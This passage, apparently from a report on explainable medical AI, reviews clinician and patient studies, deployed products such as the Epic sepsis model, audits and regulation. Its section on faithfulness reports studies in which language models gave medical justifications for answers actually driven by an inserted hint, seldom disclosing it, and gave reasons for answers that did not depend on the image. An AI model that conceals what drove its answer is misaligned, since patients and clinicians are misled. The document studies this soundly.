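|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 | 4.17 |

The doctors were fastest with the table but trusted it least. Highlighted text was the most trusted and the most popular. The differences in accuracy were not significant, and the cases were too easy for the study to detect much. With three answers to choose from, the doctors made only about 31 mistakes in 880 decisions. Even with the less reliable assistant they were right 95.5% of the time, so they can't have followed many of its errors. The study had no condition without an explanation.

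### Skin disease, lay people and doctors

People without medical training also use AI to interpret their symptoms, and they may respond to an explanation quite differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

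The lay people judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In half of the conditions, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and in the other half they saw the AI's answer first.

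These are the changes in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. If *p* is the share of images on which the AI is right, and people respond to it in the same way, the effect of AI with text is

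change in accuracy = 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*)

This is positive when the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. Text explanations also lead to higher accuracy than the prediction alone once the AI is right about 58% of the time, so judged only on accuracy, they look like the best choice for the public.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because it gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight. Most of the improvement came from people recognising harmless moles. Dismissing a melanoma because of a fluent explanation may delay treatment by months, which is far worse than spending an afternoon at the clinic over a harmless mole.

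GPT-4V's explanations rarely contained invented details. For one unusual but harmless mole that the AI had classified as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign, and the mole was somewhat irregular, so a lay reader had little reason to object. When the AI was right, people were more accurate with text that dermatologists had rated as poor than with equally poor heat maps or similar images. They seem to have responded more to the presence of an explanation than to its quality.

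The primary care physicians had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases, without patient history. Without AI, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, by 25.8 points when it gave only a prediction and by 17.7 points when it added a written explanation. The 8.1-point difference between the two versions is not significant (the interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better), so adding the explanation may have been no worse than giving the prediction alone.

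Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author, who explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

The physicians' starting accuracy of 11.5% makes this hard to judge. They saw about 380 photographs with a wrong AI prediction. At that accuracy, they would have first diagnosed only about 44 of them correctly, or roughly 11 for each kind of explanation, and wrong advice could lower their accuracy only in those cases. A physician who switched from her own wrong diagnosis to the AI's would count as unaffected, because both were wrong. The physicians may well have resisted bad advice, but their accuracy would have been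 much the same if they hadn't.

A group of 320 medical students did the same task and relied on the AI more, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. This evidence depends partly on how reliance was measured. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. Lay people chose between two answers, so anyone who was wrong whenever the AI was wrong must have agreed with it. But the students faced hundreds of possible skin diseases, so a student could ignore the AI, make a different mistake and still count as deferential.

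Showing the AI's answer first did not significantly change final accuracy, but it increased the share of deferential physicians, with the largest rise (19 percentage points) among those given text explanations. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The text explanations had one measurable benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI).

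### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Spitzer and colleagues found that detailed text helped radiologists most, while Xu and colleagues found that text helped primary care physicians least. Part of the conflict comes from the comparison groups. In both studies, physicians did better with text than with no AI, by 12.2 and 17.7 points. The results differ only when text is compared with a simpler output, where Spitzer and colleagues found a gain of 7.2 points and Xu and colleagues found a loss of 8.1. The intervals for these two differences overlap, so both studies are consistent with a true benefit of two or three points.

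The studies also differed in whether the model that wrote the explanation had made the diagnosis. GPT-4 explained its own diagnoses to the radiologists. In the skin study, separate image networks made the predictions, and GPT-4V then wrote a reason for each one, whether or not the prediction was correct. None of GPT-4's wrong step-by-step diagnoses came with a correct explanation, so an attentive radiologist had a chance to notice the mistake. But when a second model justifies a fixed prediction, its explanation can cite only features that are really in the photograph, as GPT-4V's did for the irregular mole.

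The readers also differed in expertise. A radiologist who reads that the liver contains many masses can check the scan, and she knows what such masses usually mean. The primary care physicians were working outside their specialty from a single photograph. Telling a doctor that a rash has a raised edge won't help her much if she doesn't know which diseases cause raised edges.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the diagnoses and doctors the same and changing only which model writes the text, but neither study did this.

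### Does the text report what produced the answer?

A language model's explanation of its answer may omit the factors that determined that answer. Researchers usually can't inspect the internal workings of commercial models, so they change the input and check whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In the first test, each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, and average accuracy fell by one to five points.

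Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence that the stated reasons often did not drive the answers. But a reason can contribute to an answer even when the other evidence is enough to reach it. One of the questions describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A good doctor would count the silver hair among her reasons, but she would probably still reach the diagnosis from the other findings if those words were hidden. Tests that hide part of an X-ray have the same weakness when the evidence appears in several places.

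The researchers also found that blanking out a quotation changed a higher proportion of wrong answers to right than of right answers to wrong. The difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT-5, which had originally answered just eight questions wrongly.

The hint test is harder to explain away. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question, sometimes naming a wrong option:

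| Model | Accuracy without hint | Wrong hint followed | Fall in accuracy with wrong hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The hint clearly changed the answers, but the explanations from two of the models almost never mentioned it. They gave medical reasons for an option that the models would mostly have rejected without the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half of the time, but Claude followed it no less often than the other two models did. A subtler cue, three worked examples in which the correct option was always B, had little effect on how often the models chose B.

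*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which does not concern medicine, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, and a model may treat a user's hint as an instruction. But the omission matters in a clinic. For example, a referral form might say "probable pneumonia" and the model might report pneumonia, citing a shadow in the right lung. If the answer came from the form, the radiologist would be mistaking her colleague's guess for a second opinion.

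*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are misleading signs of faithfulness in clinical decision support. Its test also works by changing the input, which can show that a fact influenced the answer but not how the model used it.

### Taking the evidence out of the image

The most direct way to check a model's claim that it sees a shadow on an X-ray is to remove the shadow. The simplest tests remove the whole image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested four models on 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, all chosen because they require the image. The models had to give an answer and step-by-step reasoning, first with the image and then with a blank in its place. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always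 need the image* that accuracy fell by more than 25% for GPT-4o, but by less than 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0. The last three must have got most of their right answers from the written history, so any description of the image in their reasoning contributed little.

A doctor can't discover whether a model's answer is based on the image by challenging it. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), which also used 60 Italian exam questions, a model noted that the image was blank on 35 of them but declined to answer only four to six. When researchers cited an invented consensus for another answer, the model changed its answer 94.4% of the time with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. When they only expressed doubt, it did so 62.5% and 51.8% of the time. Overall, it changed its answers about as often with the blank image as with the real one.

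*OpenMedReason* (2026) found that blank images lowered the accuracy of five models by roughly 25% and their reasoning-quality scores by 30% to 51%. This suggests that the reasoning text depends on the image more than the final answer does, and that a careful reader might notice something wrong when the image is missing. However, the score measures how well the reasoning fits the case, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

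Lotfinia and colleagues used a less obvious test than a blank image. They swapped each chest X-ray for another patient's and repeated the same yes-or-no question. Three models that could read images, Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5, repeated about half of their originally correct answers even when the new X-ray had the opposite label. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question regardless of the image. They also cite an earlier finding that more than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers on clinical image challenges came with flawed reasoning, most often about the image.

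Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, made a more precise change to test nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They used software to paint over the lesion in 219 images, such as a polyp in the bowel or a tumour in the brain, and left the rest alone. Since a model might simply react to signs of editing, they also made a matching edit elsewhere in each image with the lesion intact. Their main measure is

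evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased lesions denied − share of intact lesions denied

A model that ignores the image scores 0, as does one that reacts only to editing. A perfect model scores 1. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score of the nine models, 0.47. It denied 58.9% of the erased lesions and 11.9% of the intact ones.

The nine models were correct on 83% to 89% of images with a lesion, but reported a lesion on 41% to 62% of the images from which the researchers had erased it. None reported a lesion on a blank image, so the question alone did not produce these answers. The surrounding tissue or the instruments in view may have contributed. The researchers also tried a cautionary prompt and the highest reasoning setting on three of the models, and each still reported more than a third of the erased lesions.

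Some lesions were not fully erased. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 images they judged clear, the models still reported the finding 43% of the time (32% to 56%). These are interim results from two specialists, but they suggest that poor editing only partly explains why the models report erased findings.

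Gurram and colleagues scored the models' answers but not their reasoning. They did not measure how often a model reported an erased polyp and then described it, which would be a false explanation. Afolabi and colleagues used three models from 2025, which appear to be the newest whose medical reasoning text has been tested with hints. In the clinical experiments, the radiologists and primary care physicians read explanations from older models, all versions of GPT-4.

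## Deployed systems, audit and regulation

In an experiment, researchers choose the cases and decide how often the system is wrong, but a product in daily use is used on whichever patients arrive, and its faults may go unnoticed until someone outside the company tests it. Independent researchers have closely studied two products in daily use, one that warns of sepsis and one that warns of low blood pressure during surgery.

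### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes the electronic record software in many American hospitals, supplied a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, which doctors could have read as a weighted sum, but the model was proprietary and Epic did not publish the weights. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

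*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. In 1,000 stays, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would correctly flag about 23 of those and wrongly flag about 158 of the other 930, so only about one alert in eight would be correct.

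Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it can't raise the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests elsewhere with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model may have been useful at some hospitals and no better than guessing at others.

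One problem was that the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score goes up, and the model then warns her about a patient she is already treating. Many evaluations use the highest score from a patient's whole stay, so that late warning can count as a success.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model's AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but fell to 0.47 when they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. Much of the information behind the model's predictions had apparently come from the doctors, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues had warned could happen with hospital charges.

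Epic then rebuilt the model. Casey Ross reported in STAT in 2022 that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a different definition of when sepsis begins, and that Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than the old version's, but performance still varied between institutions and the model produced many alerts, most of them false. As with the COVID-19 tree, even a fairly accurate model gives mostly false alarms when few patients have the condition.

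An independent test revealed the model's poor performance without using any explanation. A published list of inputs would still have helped, because a doctor who saw antibiotic orders on it could have guessed that the warnings would often come too late to be useful. The list would not have shown that the model would miss two-thirds of the cases.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index, a number from 0 to 100 that anaesthetists use to anticipate hypotension, defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The software calculates the index from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. According to the review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the index's developers reported an AUC of 0.95 for predictions 15 minutes ahead and 0.97 for predictions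 five minutes ahead.

The developers of the Hypotension Prediction Index counted pressures below 65 mmHg as hypotension and pressures above 75 mmHg as its absence, and left out the range between. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) argues that this omission may have made the index look more accurate than it is.

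Suppose 100 patients have a blood pressure of 70, and 30 of them will fall below 65 within 15 minutes. Those 30 enter the training data as examples of patients about to become hypotensive. The other 70 patients are left out, because examples of safe patients must have a pressure above 75. The model therefore learns that a pressure of 70 nearly always leads to hypotension, although the true risk is 30%. If the developers choose their test patients in the same way, this overestimate will look accurate in testing.

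The current pressure already separates the two groups well, so a model trained like this is under little pressure to learn anything subtle about the wave. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* reports a study of 100 surgical patients in which the index and the current pressure had an inverse rank correlation of 0.99, with the index rising as the pressure fell. Two scores that put patients in the same order have the same AUC, so an index this close to the blood pressure can hardly predict much better than the number already on the monitor.

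The main defence of the index is that it has reduced hypotension in randomised trials. In a trial with 99 patients, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, anaesthetists in one group started treatment when the index reached 85. The researchers measured hypotension as the average number of mmHg below 65 over the whole operation. A patient who spends six minutes at 60 during a three-hour operation scores

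(5 × 6) ÷ 180 = 0.17 mmHg

The median was 0.16 with the index and 0.50 with standard care. Patients in the index group also had more high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises it.

*The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* describes an earlier pilot trial in 214 patients that found no reduction. The trial's researchers suggested that the warnings came too late, the treatment instructions were too complicated, or anaesthetists ignored the alerts.

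The positive trial tested an early alarm together with a treatment protocol, so it doesn't show that the alarm had to come from this index. An anaesthetist who followed the same protocol whenever mean arterial pressure dropped to, say, 72 mmHg might have done just as well. Because it was unclear whether blood pressure alone could replace the index, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) made the more relevant comparison in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*. They compared the index with plain pressure thresholds on how early each gave a warning, how many alerts were right and how many falls in pressure each missed.

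Critics found this fault by reading how the developers had chosen their data and then comparing the index with a simple alternative. A feature attribution would probably not have revealed it. Many features of the pressure wave change with the pressure itself, so attributing the prediction to a mix of them could have looked like sophisticated physiology.

### A certified product that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, tested Prof. Valmed, a certified product that uses a language model to support diagnosis. At seven hospitals in two countries, 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first alone and then with either Prof. Valmed or conventional search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises the results.

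| | Prof. Valmed | Search tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis first, before using the tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Right diagnosis first, after using the tool | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Both groups improved by about the same amount. Physicians with Prof. Valmed were no more confident than the others, but they rated the quality and timeliness of the support more highly. The researchers also reported over-reliance on the product.

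Yesil Science presents this as a warning about rapid, confident errors, which seems too harsh. The doctors with Prof. Valmed were about as accurate as the others and took less than half the time, which a busy clinic would value. But a hospital that bought the product to catch missed diagnoses would be disappointed, and it wouldn't learn of the problem from its doctors' ratings. The trial didn't compare the product with and without its explanations, so it can't show what they contributed.

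### What authorised devices disclose

A hospital that wants to check a product before buying it can usually find little public information about how it was tested. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between 2015 and 2020. Developers had tested 126 of them only on past cases. The summaries for 93 devices did not report a test at more than one site, and 59 summaries did not give the number of patients. Only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

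European documentation was not much better. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documentation of 14 certified radiology products against a long list of questions. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Missing information about training data was among the main gaps.

These studies measure what companies publish. Regulators may have seen more, but that does not help an outside auditor. The flaw in the Hypotension Prediction Index came to light because its developers had described in a paper how they chose their data. Without that description, critics could still have compared the index with blood pressure, but would have had a harder time explaining the result.

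### How a medical algorithmic audit works

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapt a software auditing method to medical algorithms and borrow from engineering the practice of listing every way a system could fail. They think developers and the hospitals that use a system should share the work of auditing it.

An audit of a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays shows why a high AUC isn't enough. Several of the auditors also found that the network had a higher AUC than radiologists. But the audit found that it made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, and that its threshold gave a different balance of errors at another hospital.

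Auditors can apply the same procedure to a learned rule. Suppose a company sells the intensive care model from the Boston data without removing one of its faulty rules. The rule changes a patient's estimated risk of death when their oxygen ratio is above 337. A hospital then decides to audit the model.

To set the scope, the auditors write down what the model is for, which patients it covers and what staff will do with the result. Comparing death rates between units is a different use from deciding who can leave intensive care. If this hospital wants the model for discharge decisions, a risk estimate that is too high would keep a patient in intensive care unnecessarily, and one that is too low could send a patient out too early.

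A failure map follows the data from the bedside to the decision and lists what could go wrong at each point. For example, if the software uses a ratio measured from arterial blood, it has to fill in a value for patients whose arterial blood staff haven't taken. A common way to rank failures is to score each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A filled-in value that affects half the patients and that nobody can see might score 6 × 8 × 9 = 432. A broken sensor that sets off an alarm might score only 8 × 2 × 2 = 32, although it is more serious when it happens.

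The auditors then collect the model's specifications, the description of its training data and any earlier test results. From these they should learn that the developers filled in the average ratio, 332.6, for the 54% of training patients who had no measured ratio.

**Errors by subgroup.** Next they look at the patients for whom the model was most wrong, and compare its errors across groups. Among patients above the threshold, 13% of those with a breathing tube died, against 4.6% of those without one. If 60% of them had a tube, the death rate for the whole group would be

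(0.6 × 13%) + (0.4 × 4.6%) = 9.6%

An estimate based on the whole group would be about twice the true risk for patients without a tube and too low for those with one.

Auditors can test a model by changing an input that shouldn't matter and running the model again. Here they could replace the filled-in value of 332.6 with 340. About 13,000 of the 24,508 patients would then meet the rule's condition on oxygen, although nothing about the patients had changed. This test works even if the company won't reveal the rule, because the hospital only needs to see whether the output changes.

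In an expert review, clinicians rate the rule without seeing the death rates, as the San Francisco clinicians did. If their ratings differ from the recorded death rates, the auditors have reason to check which patients had their oxygen ratio measured.

The company could retrain the model with two added inputs, one recording whether the patient has a breathing tube and one recording whether the ratio is missing. Otherwise, the hospital could refuse to use the model for discharge decisions. If the hospital does use it, it should track the share of patients with no measured ratio. A new policy of testing every patient's arterial blood could cut that share from 54% to almost zero, and the rule would then select quite different patients.

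Finally, a named person signs off, accepting the remaining risks of using one version of the model for one purpose. If the company updates the model, the hospital should be able to tell which tests to repeat.

The weak point is the mapping, because someone has to think of the breathing tube before anyone can compare patients with and without one. Gennatas and colleagues needed outside help to find this fault. An audit gives people several chances to notice a fault, but it can't guarantee that they will.

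### American rules on decision support

The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, but Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which software is excluded. The latest version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. Its recommendations are not legally binding, although the law it interprets is.

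Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

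The fourth criterion is a condition for avoiding device regulation, not a legal requirement to provide explanations. Software that fails it is regulated as a device rather than banned, and the company has to satisfy the FDA in other ways. Most systems that read X-rays, tissue slides or ECGs fail the first criterion anyway, so a better explanation would not change their status.

For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also identify its inputs and tell the clinician if any are missing for a patient. In one of the agency's examples, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the FDA still classes it as a device because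 the doctor can't see which facts from the record it considers or which variables influenced the recommendation.

Software for time-critical decisions also doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the clinician would have no time to review anything. On this reading, software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device, whatever it discloses. The FDA justifies the restriction by saying that the risk of automation bias increases in urgent situations. It cites only a 2004 conference paper, which is thin evidence, but later experiments on biased advice and on chest X-rays suggest that the agency was right to worry. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that companies still don't know when a decision counts as time-critical.

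The part of the guidance closest to a check on learned rules concerns inputs. The FDA wants well-understood and accepted sources to support an input's relevance to patient care. For example, it would relax enforcement for software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the software also used genetic variants with no established relevance. This test would catch a strange input but miss a wrong threshold or a familiar input that the model uses in the wrong direction. The oxygen ratio and a history of asthma are both accepted inputs, so a model could pass the test with a wrong rule about either.

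### Transparency rules for health records

Separate American rules apply to the software that holds patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers whose certified products supply a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) lists the main ones, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and validation, and the plans for monitoring it. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

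The HTI-1 Final Rule covers learned rules because it defines a predictive tool as one whose model derives relationships from training data (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). But the 31 facts that developers supply under the rule describe a tool as a whole, so a developer can supply all of them without asking a clinician whether any particular relationship makes sense.

These duties are about to end. ONC proposed to "fully remove" the requirement for these "model cards", along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria. In a February letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that it also removes the model card requirement. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to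 Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance was costly and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point but replies that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Most of the public comments opposed the change, and some made the same argument. It is a good argument, because an auditor can hardly start without a description of the training data, even if a doctor on a night shift has no use for one. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, but small ones may lack the bargaining power to get it.

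Nonalgorithmic also describes a Medicare pilot in Texas, concerning payment and not diagnosis, in which an AI system approved 62% of requests for treatment. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, which raised the total share approved to 84%. A hospital could learn something similar about its own diagnostic software by recording how often its doctors override it and who turned out to be right.

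### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the device. This covers most diagnostic software.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its results and override them, and who stay aware of automation bias. The Act sets no standard for how faithful an explanation has to be, so a provider might try to comply by supplying a heat map that would fail the laboratory tests.

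Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it applies only to a separate list of uses. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients but not diagnostic devices in general, so a patient whose X-ray a network has misread would usually have no such right under the Act.

None of the high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due in stages from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. The regulation entered into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to a European Parliament summary, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those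 covered by EU product law, including medical devices. Until then, diagnostic products need to satisfy existing medical device law, which requires clinical evidence that they are safe and perform as intended.

The AI Act's requirements for medical AI may be reduced before they take effect. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains that the Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where product law already contains similar ones. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, written before the amendment passed, describes a further proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

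The AI Act also requires providers to examine their training data for errors, gaps and bias. A careful provider might find the miscoded coma scores this way and ask a clinician about them. But neither the Act nor the American regulations require clinicians to check the rules a model has learned. A company could sell the intensive care model in either market without anyone examining its oxygen rule, if the documents met the requirements and the model was accurate enough on test patients.
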